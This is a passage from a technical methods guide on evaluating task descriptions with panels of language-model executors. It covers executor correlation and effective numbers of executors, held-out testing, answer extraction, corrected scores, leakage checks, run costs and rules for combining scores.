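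So a panel of the best models from each company may be less varied than it looks. Weaker executors can add variety, provided they pass the screening with gold descriptions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect of accuracy may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are nearly right and good models may be more likely to choose them. Their result is a reason to vary both model size and family, but it doesn't show how much variety this would add to a panel of executors.

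### How many executors are worth having

The number of executors depends on which errors they average out. The formula in the previous section put measurement error into the same term as genuine differences in how executors respond to a description. Separating the two gives

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The first three terms are as before, $c_{ij}$ is now only the description-by-executor term, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the sampling noise from using a limited number of inputs.

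The executor's level $b_j$ still cancels in comparisons between descriptions, but not in a single description's score. This is the distinction between relative and absolute error in *generalizability theory*, the branch of statistics that divides measurement error among its sources. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies the distinction to models that rate patients. Its relative error includes only effects that change the comparison between patients, while its absolute error also includes a model's general tendency to rate high or low. The same formulas apply with descriptions in place of patients and executors in place of raters.

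Suppose $c_{ij}$ has a standard deviation of 0.06, and the noise has one of 0.04 with 100 inputs. These are illustrative values but not arbitrary ones. The Navigate table gives about 0.05 for the description-by-executor term after subtracting noise, and 0.04 is what chance alone produces at 80% accuracy. If the evaluator can afford 500 calls per description, one executor can process 500 inputs, or five independent executors can process 100 each. The standard errors are

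$$\sqrt{0.06^2 + \frac{0.04^2}{5}} \approx 0.063 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.06^2 + 0.04^2}{5}} \approx 0.032$$

Both designs have the same sampling noise because they use the same number of calls. The whole improvement comes from averaging the description-by-executor term. Even with unlimited inputs, the single-executor design would not get below 0.060.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives an extreme real example of the same problem. It compared models on test items placed inside 36 prompt wrappers, and the results depended heavily on which wrapper went with which model. Reliability, the share of variance that comes from real differences between models, would reach only 0.021 with unlimited items but 0.541 with unlimited wrappers. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that models recommend, uses a similar formula to decide whether an audit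 needs more repeats or more models.

Real executors probably aren't independent. If the description-by-executor terms of any two executors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average over $K$ executors contains $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_j c_{ij}\Big) = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{K^2}\big[K + K(K-1)\rho\big] = \sigma_c^2\,\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

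*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation for correlated votes. Independent executors would have variance $\sigma_c^2/K$, so the correlated ones are worth

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent executors. This is the *effective number of executors*, and the expression is known as the Kish formula, after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. At a correlation of 0.39, five executors are worth 1.95, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The standard error in the example rises from 0.032 to 0.047.

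Using the same inputs for every executor adds another error. Some of it is harmless, because an input that is hard under every description lowers all their scores equally. But if the test set happens to contain few irregular nouns, "Add 's' to the end of each word" will score too high with every executor that follows it literally, and adding more such executors won't help. The last column below assumes that half of the sampling variance is of this kind. All rows use about 500 calls per description.

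| Executors | Inputs for each | Standard error if independent | With correlation 0.39 | With correlation 0.39 and half the noise shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 167 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.058 |

In the last column, ten executors are worse than three because each extra executor leaves fewer inputs for all of them. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but three to five executors look like a reasonable choice under a fixed budget. Someone with a larger budget should probably add more inputs before adding a sixth executor.

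Even a decent panel leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single pair of descriptions. If each score has a standard error of 0.047, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.066, so a lead of five points on one task means little. Comparing two inducers over 24 tasks is much more precise. If the errors are independent between tasks, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.013.

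### Nine judges and two votes

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli measured how much information a panel of judges contains. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences from MNLI, which uses the same three-way question as the ANLI test described above. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a judge's label counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

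Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a string of zeros and ones and correlated the strings for all 36 pairs of judges. The correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, with a mean of 0.391. The Kish formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. Groups of five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average, or 90% of the full panel's total.

The judges were all wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, compared with the real panel's 72.0%.

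The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the better explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better reply) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel's 0.2-point lead on MNLI could easily be due to chance. Kohli points out that finding the best judge requires the correct answers, which an evaluator may not have, and taking the highest of nine scores also slightly inflates the best judge's score. But that inflation can't explain the best judge's 6.5-point lead on SNLI. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped the panel.

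Using judges from different model families did little to make this panel's votes more independent. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the most similar. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average group of seven. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models make similar errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, reducing the full panel to 1.94 effective votes.

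### Why two votes need not mean two executors

Kohli's correlation does not imply that nine executors are also worth about two, because it concerns errors on individual items, and judges err together partly because some items are hard. When a panel compares descriptions, an input that is equally hard under all of them lowers every score by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison. The number of independent executors a panel is worth depends on the correlation of $c_{ij}$, which measures whether executors respond unusually well or badly to the *same descriptions*.

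Faisal and colleagues' results suggest that models can make similar errors without responding similarly to instructions. The correlation between their models' errors averaged 0.41, almost the same as Kohli's figure. If shared errors meant shared responses to instructions, advice should transfer best between the models with the most similar errors. But over 228 tests, the rank correlation between error similarity and the gain from another model's advice was 0.10, which could easily be chance. Transferred advice also fixed 21.3% of the failures the two models shared, against 47.3% of those only the receiving model had made. Many of the shared failures were probably hard problems that no short advice would fix. The study has only four models from two families, too few to be conclusive.

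Chlenski and colleagues found an average squared correlation of 0.092 for models' responses to changes of prompt, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 in size. That number can't go into the formula either, because it mixes the description-by-executor term with real differences between prompts and with noise on individual items. The right value for a panel of executors could be above or below 0.39, and the example above uses 0.39 only for lack of a better number.

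### Measuring overlap

The Kish formula is misleading if the correlation includes agreement on correct answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The votes varied about three times as much as independent votes would, which gave a correlation of about 0.52 and only 1.6 effective evaluations. However, this calculation pooled relevant and irrelevant packages. Five perfect models would always vote together, so they would also appear to be worth a single model.

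*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns about this mistake and recommends computing the correlation separately for items with the same true answer. The mistake probably makes the 1.6 too low. Kohli avoided it by correlating errors instead of votes.

For a panel of executors, the equivalent mistake would be to correlate their raw scores. These will rise and fall together simply because some descriptions are better than others. The evaluator has to remove description quality first, which takes a pilot table with perhaps 20 or 30 varied descriptions, including some ambiguous ones:

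1. Subtract each executor's average from its column, then subtract each description's average from its row. What remains estimates $c_{ij}$ plus noise.
2. Correlate the remainders of every pair of executors. To keep lucky inputs from creating a correlation, compute one executor's remainders from half of the inputs and the other's from the other half.
3. Look for pairs that are far more similar than the rest, and consider replacing one of the two.

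The subtraction makes the remainders in each row add up to zero, so the correlations can't all be positive. If the executors are equally variable, the correlations average −1/(K − 1) for a panel of K, which is −0.25 for a panel of five. Two executors with a correlation of zero are more alike than average, and two with a correlation of 0.5 are close to duplicates.

Kim and colleagues' agreement rate is a percentage of matching wrong answers, not a correlation, so it doesn't belong in the Kish formula. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy, treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities models assign to their answers. CAPA can help to spot near-copies, but like the other measures, it is based on answers to items, not responses to descriptions.

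Detecting a bias that all the panel's executors share requires a reader from outside the panel. If every executor reads "Reverse the input" as an instruction to reverse the letters, but the intended readers would reverse the meaning, the subtraction attributes the low score to the description's quality. In the variance example, a correlation of 0.39 implies a shared error with a standard deviation of about 0.037, which adding more similar executors would not reduce.

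### Testing the result on an executor outside the panel

The *held-out executor test* uses one executor that passed the screening but is not on the panel, ideally from a model family not represented there. The evaluator fixes the panel and the rule for combining scores, ranks the descriptions, and only then runs them on the held-out executor, preferably with new inputs. The evaluator then reports how often the panel and the held-out executor agree on which of two descriptions is better. For comparison, the evaluator does the same with a single executor from the panel, given as many calls as the whole panel had. If that executor agrees with the held-out executor as often as the panel does, the panel has brought no benefit.

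In the Navigate table, the prompt with the highest average on four executors can do badly on the fifth. When each executor is left out in turn, in the order of the table's columns, the prompt chosen on the other four ranks third, last, fourth, third and last out of five on the one left out. A random choice would rank third on average.

Much of this failure comes from breaking the rule about source models. In four of the five rounds, the panel included DeepSeek-1.5B and the winner was the prompt tuned on that model. The prompts were also close in quality. The exercise shows that a high average over four executors can be useless for predicting performance on a fifth, but for these two reasons it doesn't show that panels fail in general.

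Published tests usually learn prompts on one model, not a panel, and try them on another, with varying results. *EEVEE* (2026) learned prompts on the small model Qwen3-4B, and they raised the average score of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 from 39.75 to 54.10. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 12 points on each of two sets of formula and theorem questions and 34 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. A gain that large for a strong model may mean the prompt fixed the format of its answers.

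*APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts for separating the conversations in a group chat. With Qwen3.5-9B, rewriting the part of the prompt labelled "chat" worked better than rewriting the task instructions. When the same prompts ran on Gemma-4-12B, most versions with the rewritten chat part scored below the starting prompt, while those with rewritten task instructions matched or beat it. The chess prompts of Lesort and colleagues also showed that the same text can help one new model and harm another, so the result from a single held-out executor can be misleading by chance. If the budget allows, it's better to repeat the test with a second one. If an evaluator moves the held-out executor into the panel after a failed test, the next test needs a new one.

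An early attempt to choose prompts with more than one model shows that which models are on a panel can matter more than how many. In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that make a model complete a fact, such as the birthplace of Dante. The search program AutoPrompt built each prompt from five tokens. It normally uses one model both to propose candidates and to select among them. Rakotonirina and colleagues used different models for the two steps and tested the resulting prompts on 15 models, all now obsolete.

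| Proposes candidates | Selects among them | Average accuracy over 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 26.87% |
| T5 | T5 | 18.88% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 18.94% |
| BERT | T5 | 29.48% |
| BERT | GPT-2 | 26.99% |
| T5 | GPT-2 | 15.98% |

Using T5 to select among BERT's candidates helped those two models and also raised the average over the other 13 from 24.67% to 27.43%. But T5 with GPT-2 did worse than either model alone. The absolute scores are also unimpressive, since always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would score 26.91%. Most of the prompts were barely readable, such as "devised by billion fielding maker" for a product's manufacturer, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary task descriptions.

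Rakotonirina and colleagues also tried to predict which mixtures would work. They combined BERT with each of the 15 models and compared the mixture's average accuracy with the partner's accuracy when it proposed, selected and ran its own prompts. The correlation was 0.22 when BERT proposed the candidates and 0.49 when BERT selected them. They call the partner's own accuracy a good predictor, which seems too strong for a correlation of 0.22. When BERT proposed, most of the other models selected better than BERT did, so a second model usually helped when the candidates were good.

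## Running the panel and correcting each executor's score

Every executor on a panel should attempt the same inputs under conditions that differ only in the description. If something else changes, such as the prompt layout or the marking program, that change may cause a gap between two scores.

### One run, step by step

For the pluralization task, a run could go like this:

1. Draw 100 nouns that the inducer never saw. Every executor gets all 100 with each description, with a gold description, and with no description at all.
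2. Build every prompt from the same parts: the description, the noun, and a fixed line asking for the answer after the words "Final answer:". The fixed line must not mention plurals.
3. Send the prompt in each model's own chat format.
4. Use the same decoding settings and length limit throughout.
5. Extract and mark all the answers with one program.
6. Log the full reply, the rule that found the answer, and the outcome.
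7. Repeat a small part of the run to see how much the scores change by themselves.

A *chat format* is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Developers train each model family on different markers, so using one family's markers for every executor would make the others perform worse, regardless of the description. The software that comes with an open model usually adds the right markers, and hosting services add them automatically. Some formats also insert a standing instruction by default, which the evaluator should remove or make identical for all executors.

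*Decoding* is how each next token is picked from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which removes deliberate randomness. Some hosted reasoning models don't offer greedy decoding, and for those the evaluator can only fix the reasoning effort and record it. The length limit should be generous. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports almost no unreadable answers in most of its settings, but one 8-billion-parameter model often failed to give a readable answer to hard mathematics problems at reasoning lengths of 128 to 512 tokens.

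Even with greedy decoding, a hosted model may answer the same prompt differently on another day. It's tempting to run everything three times and average, but new inputs are a better use of the same calls. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between inputs in the chance of a correct answer, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between runs on a single input. With $N$ inputs and $R$ runs of each,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{EA}) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\Big) = \frac{R\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{NR}$$

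For a fixed number of calls $NR$, the variance is smallest when $R$ is 1. Repeats are still useful for measuring the noise, and three runs of a few descriptions on 20 inputs should be enough.

### Extracting and marking the answers

A correct answer scores zero if the marking program can't find it. The log therefore has to distinguish a wrong answer from a missing one. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics problems, sorts replies into four outcomes, which would look like this for the noun *box*:

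| Outcome | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Final answer: boxes" | Score 1 |
| Wrong answer | "Final answer: boxs" | Score 0 |
| Extraction failure | "What would you like me to do with this word?" | Score 0 and count separately |
| Hard failure | The call times out | Run it again |

That study also scored hard failures as incorrect, which makes sense for measuring how well a model works in practice, but a broken connection is missing data when the goal is to judge a description.

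Extraction programs usually try several rules in order. They look for the requested marker first, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and finally take the last number or sentence in the reply. The later rules recover some answers but also introduce errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available script that assumes English punctuation in numbers, so it can misread correct answers in French or German. The log should therefore record which rule found each answer.

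A language model can also do the extraction. *LogicSkills* (2026) audited one on 100 replies and estimated its accuracy at 98–99%. A person checked only 15 of those replies, five that another model had flagged and ten others, so the estimate depends heavily on how reliable that model's flagging was.

Published failure rates vary so much that an evaluator has to measure them for each panel. *ABCD* (2026) found that about 98% of replies from most models followed the requested format. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that 17% of replies were unusable on average, though its models had to state their confidence as well as an answer.

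Some studies leave unreadable replies out of the accuracy calculation. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did so after a manual check of 500 replies found a failure rate of 1.3%. It excluded them because the models, not the program, had caused the failures, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition. That seems a better reason to count these replies as wrong than to leave them out.

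Excluding failed responses from the score is particularly risky with task descriptions, because a vague description can cause the failures. Suppose an executor gets 60 nouns right and 20 wrong, and asks what to do with the other 20. Its accuracy is 60% if the questions count as errors and 75% if they are excluded. It's best to use 60% as the score and report the failure rate next to it.

### Format errors that look like misunderstanding

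Some marking errors won't appear in the log of extraction failures. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) had 36 open models answer 15 sets of questions and asked them to end each reply with "Final answer:". They marked the replies with ordinary text-matching rules and compared the results with the verdicts of a large language model that had the correct answers. That model agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points the rules raised or lowered the measured accuracy.

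| Model | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −21.0 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −18.4 | −30.4 |
| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3 | −30.8 | −11.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −20.2 | −12.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −25.1 | −10.3 |

On multiple-choice questions, these errors moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places among the 36 models, below many that were worse at the task. Only 0.5 of its 23.8 lost points came from replies the program couldn't parse. In nearly all the other cases, the program found an answer but failed to match it to the correct one, often because the model had added words. Using a better marker only for unparseable replies therefore helped little. On the passage questions, it raised the rules' agreement with the reference verdicts from 73.0% to 75.2%, while a small network trained to compare every answer with the correct one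 reached 89.2%.

Marking errors can also make a model look sensitive to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 phrasings of the same questions. With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the phrasing, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model marked the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005.

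The conventional method in that case compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, without reading the answers, so the contrast exaggerates what a better extraction program could achieve. On mathematics problems, where the conventional rules recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods ranked the models about equally consistently. Human markers also found some real sensitivity to phrasing, since they gave the same verdict under all 12 phrasings for only 73% of questions. Some of the ranking effects in the transfer tables above could still be marking errors.

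A model that marks answers may miss spelling errors, accepting *boxs* because the meaning is clear. A good exact-match rule is therefore safer for pluralization, but a model is probably better for marking formal rewrites of a sentence. Either way, the marker shouldn't see the description, because a plausible one could sway the verdict on a doubtful answer.

### Long answers

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) argues that large models sometimes fail because they write too much. Hakim gave 1,485 standard problems to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found 115 on which the small models did better. Hakim then asked seven of the models to answer these 115 briefly. The four large ones improved from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three small ones fell slightly from 84.4%. On two of the five problem sets, the large models overtook the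 small ones.

Hakim attributes the improvement to shorter reasoning, but the brief prompts also changed the form of the answer. For the multiple-choice questions, the original prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:", and the program marked a reply as wrong if it couldn't find a letter. The brief prompt explicitly asked for the letter. The gap between small and large models shrank by 34 to 53 points on the three multiple-choice sets, but grew by 0.8 points on the yes/no questions, where the original prompt already said to answer only "Yes" or "No". Hakim says the yes/no questions are an exception because reading a passage requires more elaboration.

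Some evidence suggests that marking errors don't explain the result. Hakim checked 200 replies by hand and found that the program had extracted 98.5% correctly. But an error rate of 1.5% over all 46,035 replies is about 690 mistakes, and many of them could fall on the 115 problems, which Hakim selected because large models scored badly on them. This selection also means that if a model's failures on these problems were partly bad luck, almost any new prompt would raise its score. The gap on arithmetic word problems also reversed, although neither prompt specified the format of the answer. That result supports Hakim's explanation better, but it comes from only 13 problems.

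The study shows that changing the prompt can reverse which models look better, but it doesn't show that long reasoning was the cause. This is a good reason to request the same answer form in every prompt given to a panel. Otherwise, a description that happens to include "reply with one letter" could beat a more accurate description that doesn't. The line requesting that form should still leave room for some reasoning, because the large models in Hakim's study dropped from 66.5% to 61.7% when they had to give the answer alone.

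### The corrected score

Executors differ in how much of a task they can guess and in how well they can do it with perfect instructions. The *corrected score* adjusts for both. Let $s_{0j}$ be executor $j$'s accuracy with no description and $s_{Gj}$ its accuracy with the gold description. Then

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - s_{0j}}{s_{Gj} - s_{0j}}$$

A corrected score of 0 means the description was no better than no description, and a score of 1 means it was as good as the gold description. Misleading descriptions can score below 0. Scores above 1 are possible because the gold description isn't always the best wording for a given executor. Evaluators shouldn't round these values to 0 or 1, since that would hide both harm and noise.

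In the pluralization table from the first section, take "Write the plural form of the given word" as the gold description, and suppose that the three executors score 0.30, 0.02 and 0.05 without any description. For "Add 's' to the end of each word", the corrected scores are

$$\tilde{s}_A = \frac{0.96-0.30}{0.98-0.30} = 0.97, \qquad \tilde{s}_B = \frac{0.74-0.02}{0.97-0.02} = 0.76, \qquad \tilde{s}_C = \frac{0.50-0.05}{0.55-0.05} = 0.90$$

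Executor C had the lowest raw score, but only because it is bad at plurals. The description gives it 90% of the benefit that the gold description does. After correction, Executor B, which follows instructions literally, provides the clearest evidence of a flaw in the description. The empty sentence "Write an output for every input" has corrected scores of 0.01, 0.00 and −0.04, so its raw score of 0.31 with Executor A no longer counts in its favor.

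The correction never changes the order of descriptions on one executor, because it subtracts the same number from all of that executor's scores and then divides them all by the same number. It does change how much the differences between those scores count when the evaluator combines scores across executors.

The correction also cancels the effect of some marking errors. If the program fails to count a random fifth of an executor's correct answers, all three accuracies fall to 80% of their true values and the ratio stays the same. This doesn't work when the share it misses depends on the description, for example if only the gold description asks for one-word answers.

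### When the divisor is small

The corrected score becomes unstable when the gold description raises an executor's accuracy only slightly. Suppose an executor gets 57 of 100 inputs right with no description, 60 with the induced one and 62 with the gold one. The corrected score is (60 − 57)/(62 − 57), or 0.6. With two more correct answers under the induced description, it would be 1.0. If the baseline gained two correct answers and the gold description lost three, both would be at 59, and the score would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

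If the three accuracies have independent errors with standard deviations $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_0$, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\tilde{s}) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \tilde{s}^2\,\sigma_G^2 + (1-\tilde{s})^2\,\sigma_0^2}}{s_G - s_0}$$

The table uses an error of 0.04 for each accuracy, as in the previous section, and a true corrected score of 0.9.

| Gain from the gold description | Standard error | If the gold and baseline accuracies were known exactly |
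|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.08 | 0.80 |

Measuring all three accuracies on the same inputs makes the errors somewhat smaller, because an unusually hard set of inputs lowers all three accuracies together. Still, an executor that barely passes the screening described above, with a gap of 0.2, gives only a rough corrected score for any single description.

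Measuring the gold and baseline accuracies on more inputs takes little extra compute, since every description's score uses the same measurements, but the last column shows that this solves only part of the problem. When an evaluation covers many tasks, it's better to add up an inducer's gains across them and divide by the total gain from the gold descriptions. Averaging the separate ratios would let one task with a tiny divisor dominate the result.

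### Simulators that already knew the answers

A small divisor often means that the executor knew the task in advance. The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from simulators, which predict another model's output. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for explanations of text classifiers. The explanations consisted of "concepts", patterns inside the classifier that the researchers summarized in a few words each.

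The simulator read a description of the task and, in most versions of the prompt, 20 example texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's output for 20 new texts. All prompts except the baselines also included concepts. Poché, Jacovi and their colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and other settings, mostly to find out which method produced the most useful concepts.

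When the simulator, GPT-4o mini, saw the real class names, the researchers could detect no difference between prompts with and without explanations. They suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped. Two Gemini models ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order.

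Poché and colleagues (2026) replicated ConSim with four other simulators and six datasets. They added explanations that marked the important words in a text and explanations that gave written reasons. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 without any explanations or examples.

For Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, concepts generally improved the score by only one to three points. Written reasons didn't reliably help any of them. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with explanations in all five comparisons, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Poché and colleagues suggest that it may just be a weaker model, and that its results could be dismissed for that reason. But removing a model because its results differ from the others' would make a panel look more consistent than it is.

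Several other results suggest that the simulators were mostly solving the task themselves:

- Three of the simulators gave the same prediction about 85% of the time.
- On film reviews, all four matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time when they saw only the task description and class names, but they matched the classifier's output on only about half the reviews.
- One method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", marked as evidence against it, while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had the same average score, 0.712, on the dataset in question.
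- Telling the simulators explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

Explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge was less useful. Poché and colleagues caution that this pattern doesn't prove the explanations went unused. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters, without reasoning, so stronger simulators might behave differently.

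Hiding the class names created the opposite problem. The sham explanation described earlier, which only revealed the name behind each label, beat the best genuine method by 0.022 and the prompts without explanations by 0.138. When the real names were visible, it differed from those prompts by 0.002. Poché and colleagues ran this comparison only with Qwen-3.5-9B, but the cause is simple enough that other models would probably show the same result.

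Executors on a panel can agree because of what they all learned in training. If five executors score 0.90 on film reviews without a description and 0.95 with the gold one, almost any description will score between those values on all five. Adding a sixth executor that also learned about film reviews in training won't help. The correction is of little use here either, because it divides by the difference between the two scores, which is only 0.05.

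Even a low baseline doesn't rule out guessing. An executor may do nothing useful with a blank prompt but guess the task as soon as some text suggests that there is one. For example, GPT-3's meaningless fragment about a friend's output prompted the executor to write passive sentences, so it would earn a positive corrected score.

### Keeping prior knowledge out of the score

The most direct remedy is to use tasks that executors can't guess. Poché and colleagues recommend novel or difficult ones. For example, an evaluator could ask for the second letter of a word followed by the word's length, so that *life* becomes *i4*. The no-description baseline would then be close to zero. The evaluator has to try the gold description first, because weaker executors may be unable to follow a rule that is too strange, even when the description is perfect.

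For classification, the evaluator can change the labels instead. In a film-review task, "A" could stand for positive and "B" for negative. The inducer has to see the new labels in its examples and state what they mean in its description. Without a description, an executor can then do no better than chance on average, which is 0.5 for two equally common labels. The evaluator can assign the letters at random in several copies of the task so that one lucky guess doesn't affect the whole result.

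Swapping the familiar labels, so that "negative" means a good review, is a harsher test of whether an executor follows a description that contradicts the labels' usual meanings. But it measures something slightly different from clarity, because an executor can fall back on the usual meanings even when the description is clear, so arbitrary letters seem the better default.

Another recommendation is to include more cases that the classifier got wrong, because a simulator can't predict the classifier's answers to those by solving the task correctly. The equivalent for executors is to include more inputs that they get wrong without a description. The evaluator should choose these inputs in a pilot and then measure the baseline again, since an executor that failed an input by chance may well succeed the next time.

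A *leakage check* looks for ways to score well without describing the task. Three are cheap to run:

- Search the descriptions for held-out inputs and answers. Optimized prompts sometimes contain copied answers, as the transfer experiments above showed.
- Add a sham description containing only a few of the inducer's input-output pairs. If it does as well as the real descriptions, a description may be scoring well because of the examples it repeats.
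- Add a correct description of a different task. If it beats the no-description baseline, part of every description's gain may come from the mere presence of an instruction.

Unlike an explanation in the simulator study, a task description is allowed to reveal what the labels mean. The rest of the prompt, including the line that sets the answer format, must not reveal this.

### What a run costs

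Running 50 descriptions on 100 inputs with five executors takes 25,000 calls. The gold description and the no-description baseline together add 1,000, and each sham description adds 500. ConSim used nearly the same number of prompts, averaging about 2,000 tokens, and cost around $7 with GPT-4o mini. Most task descriptions need much shorter prompts, but executors that reason at length could cost many times more.

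An evaluator who only wants the best description can first screen all 50 on 20 inputs, which takes 5,000 calls. Running the best ten on the other 80 inputs takes another 4,000, for a total of 9,000. Those ten were probably a little lucky on the first 20 inputs, so their scores over all 100 will be slightly too high. Using only the last 80 for the final comparison avoids this and takes no extra calls.

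The screening can also discard the best description. If accuracy is around 80% and all five executors share half of the sampling variance, as in the last column of the panel-size table, the panel mean over 20 inputs has a standard error of about 0.07. At that standard error, the best of the 50 descriptions misses the top ten about 4% of the time if their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, and about 28% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.05. In the second case, the descriptions that remain are nearly as good.

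Descriptions whose advantage lies in rare cases are most at risk. If 5% of the nouns are irregular, a random set of 20 contains none of them 36% of the time. A description that covers irregular plurals would then look no better than one that leaves them out. The evaluator can prevent this by including known difficult types in the 20 inputs, though the final 80 should keep the normal proportions. Screening on one cheap executor would save another 4,000 calls but would bring back the dependence on a single model that the panel is meant to avoid.

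To check whether screening rejected good descriptions, the evaluator can pick two of the 40 rejected descriptions at random and run them on the remaining inputs, which takes 800 more calls. If either finishes in the top ten, the screening was too strict. Screening is unsuitable for comparing inducers by the average quality of their descriptions, because it keeps only each inducer's best ones. For that comparison, a random sample of each inducer's descriptions is a better way to save calls.

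## Combining the scores by mean, minimum or rank

A panel gives each description several scores, and an evaluator who wants to pick the best description needs a rule for combining them. The choice of rule can decide the winner. Suppose a strong, a middling and a weak executor score two descriptions like this:

| Description | Strong | Middle | Weak | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
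| B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Description A has the higher mean score, and description B has the higher minimum. A might be terse and leave one step for the reader to infer, while B might spell that step out but add some clutter.

### What each rule measures

The same choice comes up in teaching. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) considers a teacher who has to use one set of examples for many students with different ways of learning. Even a teacher who knows exactly how each student learns usually can't teach all of them perfectly, so the teacher aims for the lowest average error or for the lowest error in the worst student. For description $i$ and a panel of $K$ executors, the corresponding scores are

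$$\text{mean}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{min}_i = \min_j\, s_{ij}$$

The *panel mean* is the expected accuracy of an executor drawn uniformly at random from the panel. A gain on one executor can offset a loss on another. Description A is 10 and 8 points ahead on the first two executors and 12 points behind on the third, so its mean is (10 + 8 − 12)/3 = 2 points higher.

The *panel minimum* is the accuracy of whichever executor does worst with the description. An executor outside the panel may do worse. Raising A's score on the strong executor from 0.96 to 1.00 would leave A's minimum at 0.42.

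The *average of the lowest few* scores lies between the minimum and the mean. It equals the minimum if it includes only one score and the mean if it includes all of them. Averaging the lowest two gives A 0.66 and B 0.68, so B ranks higher.

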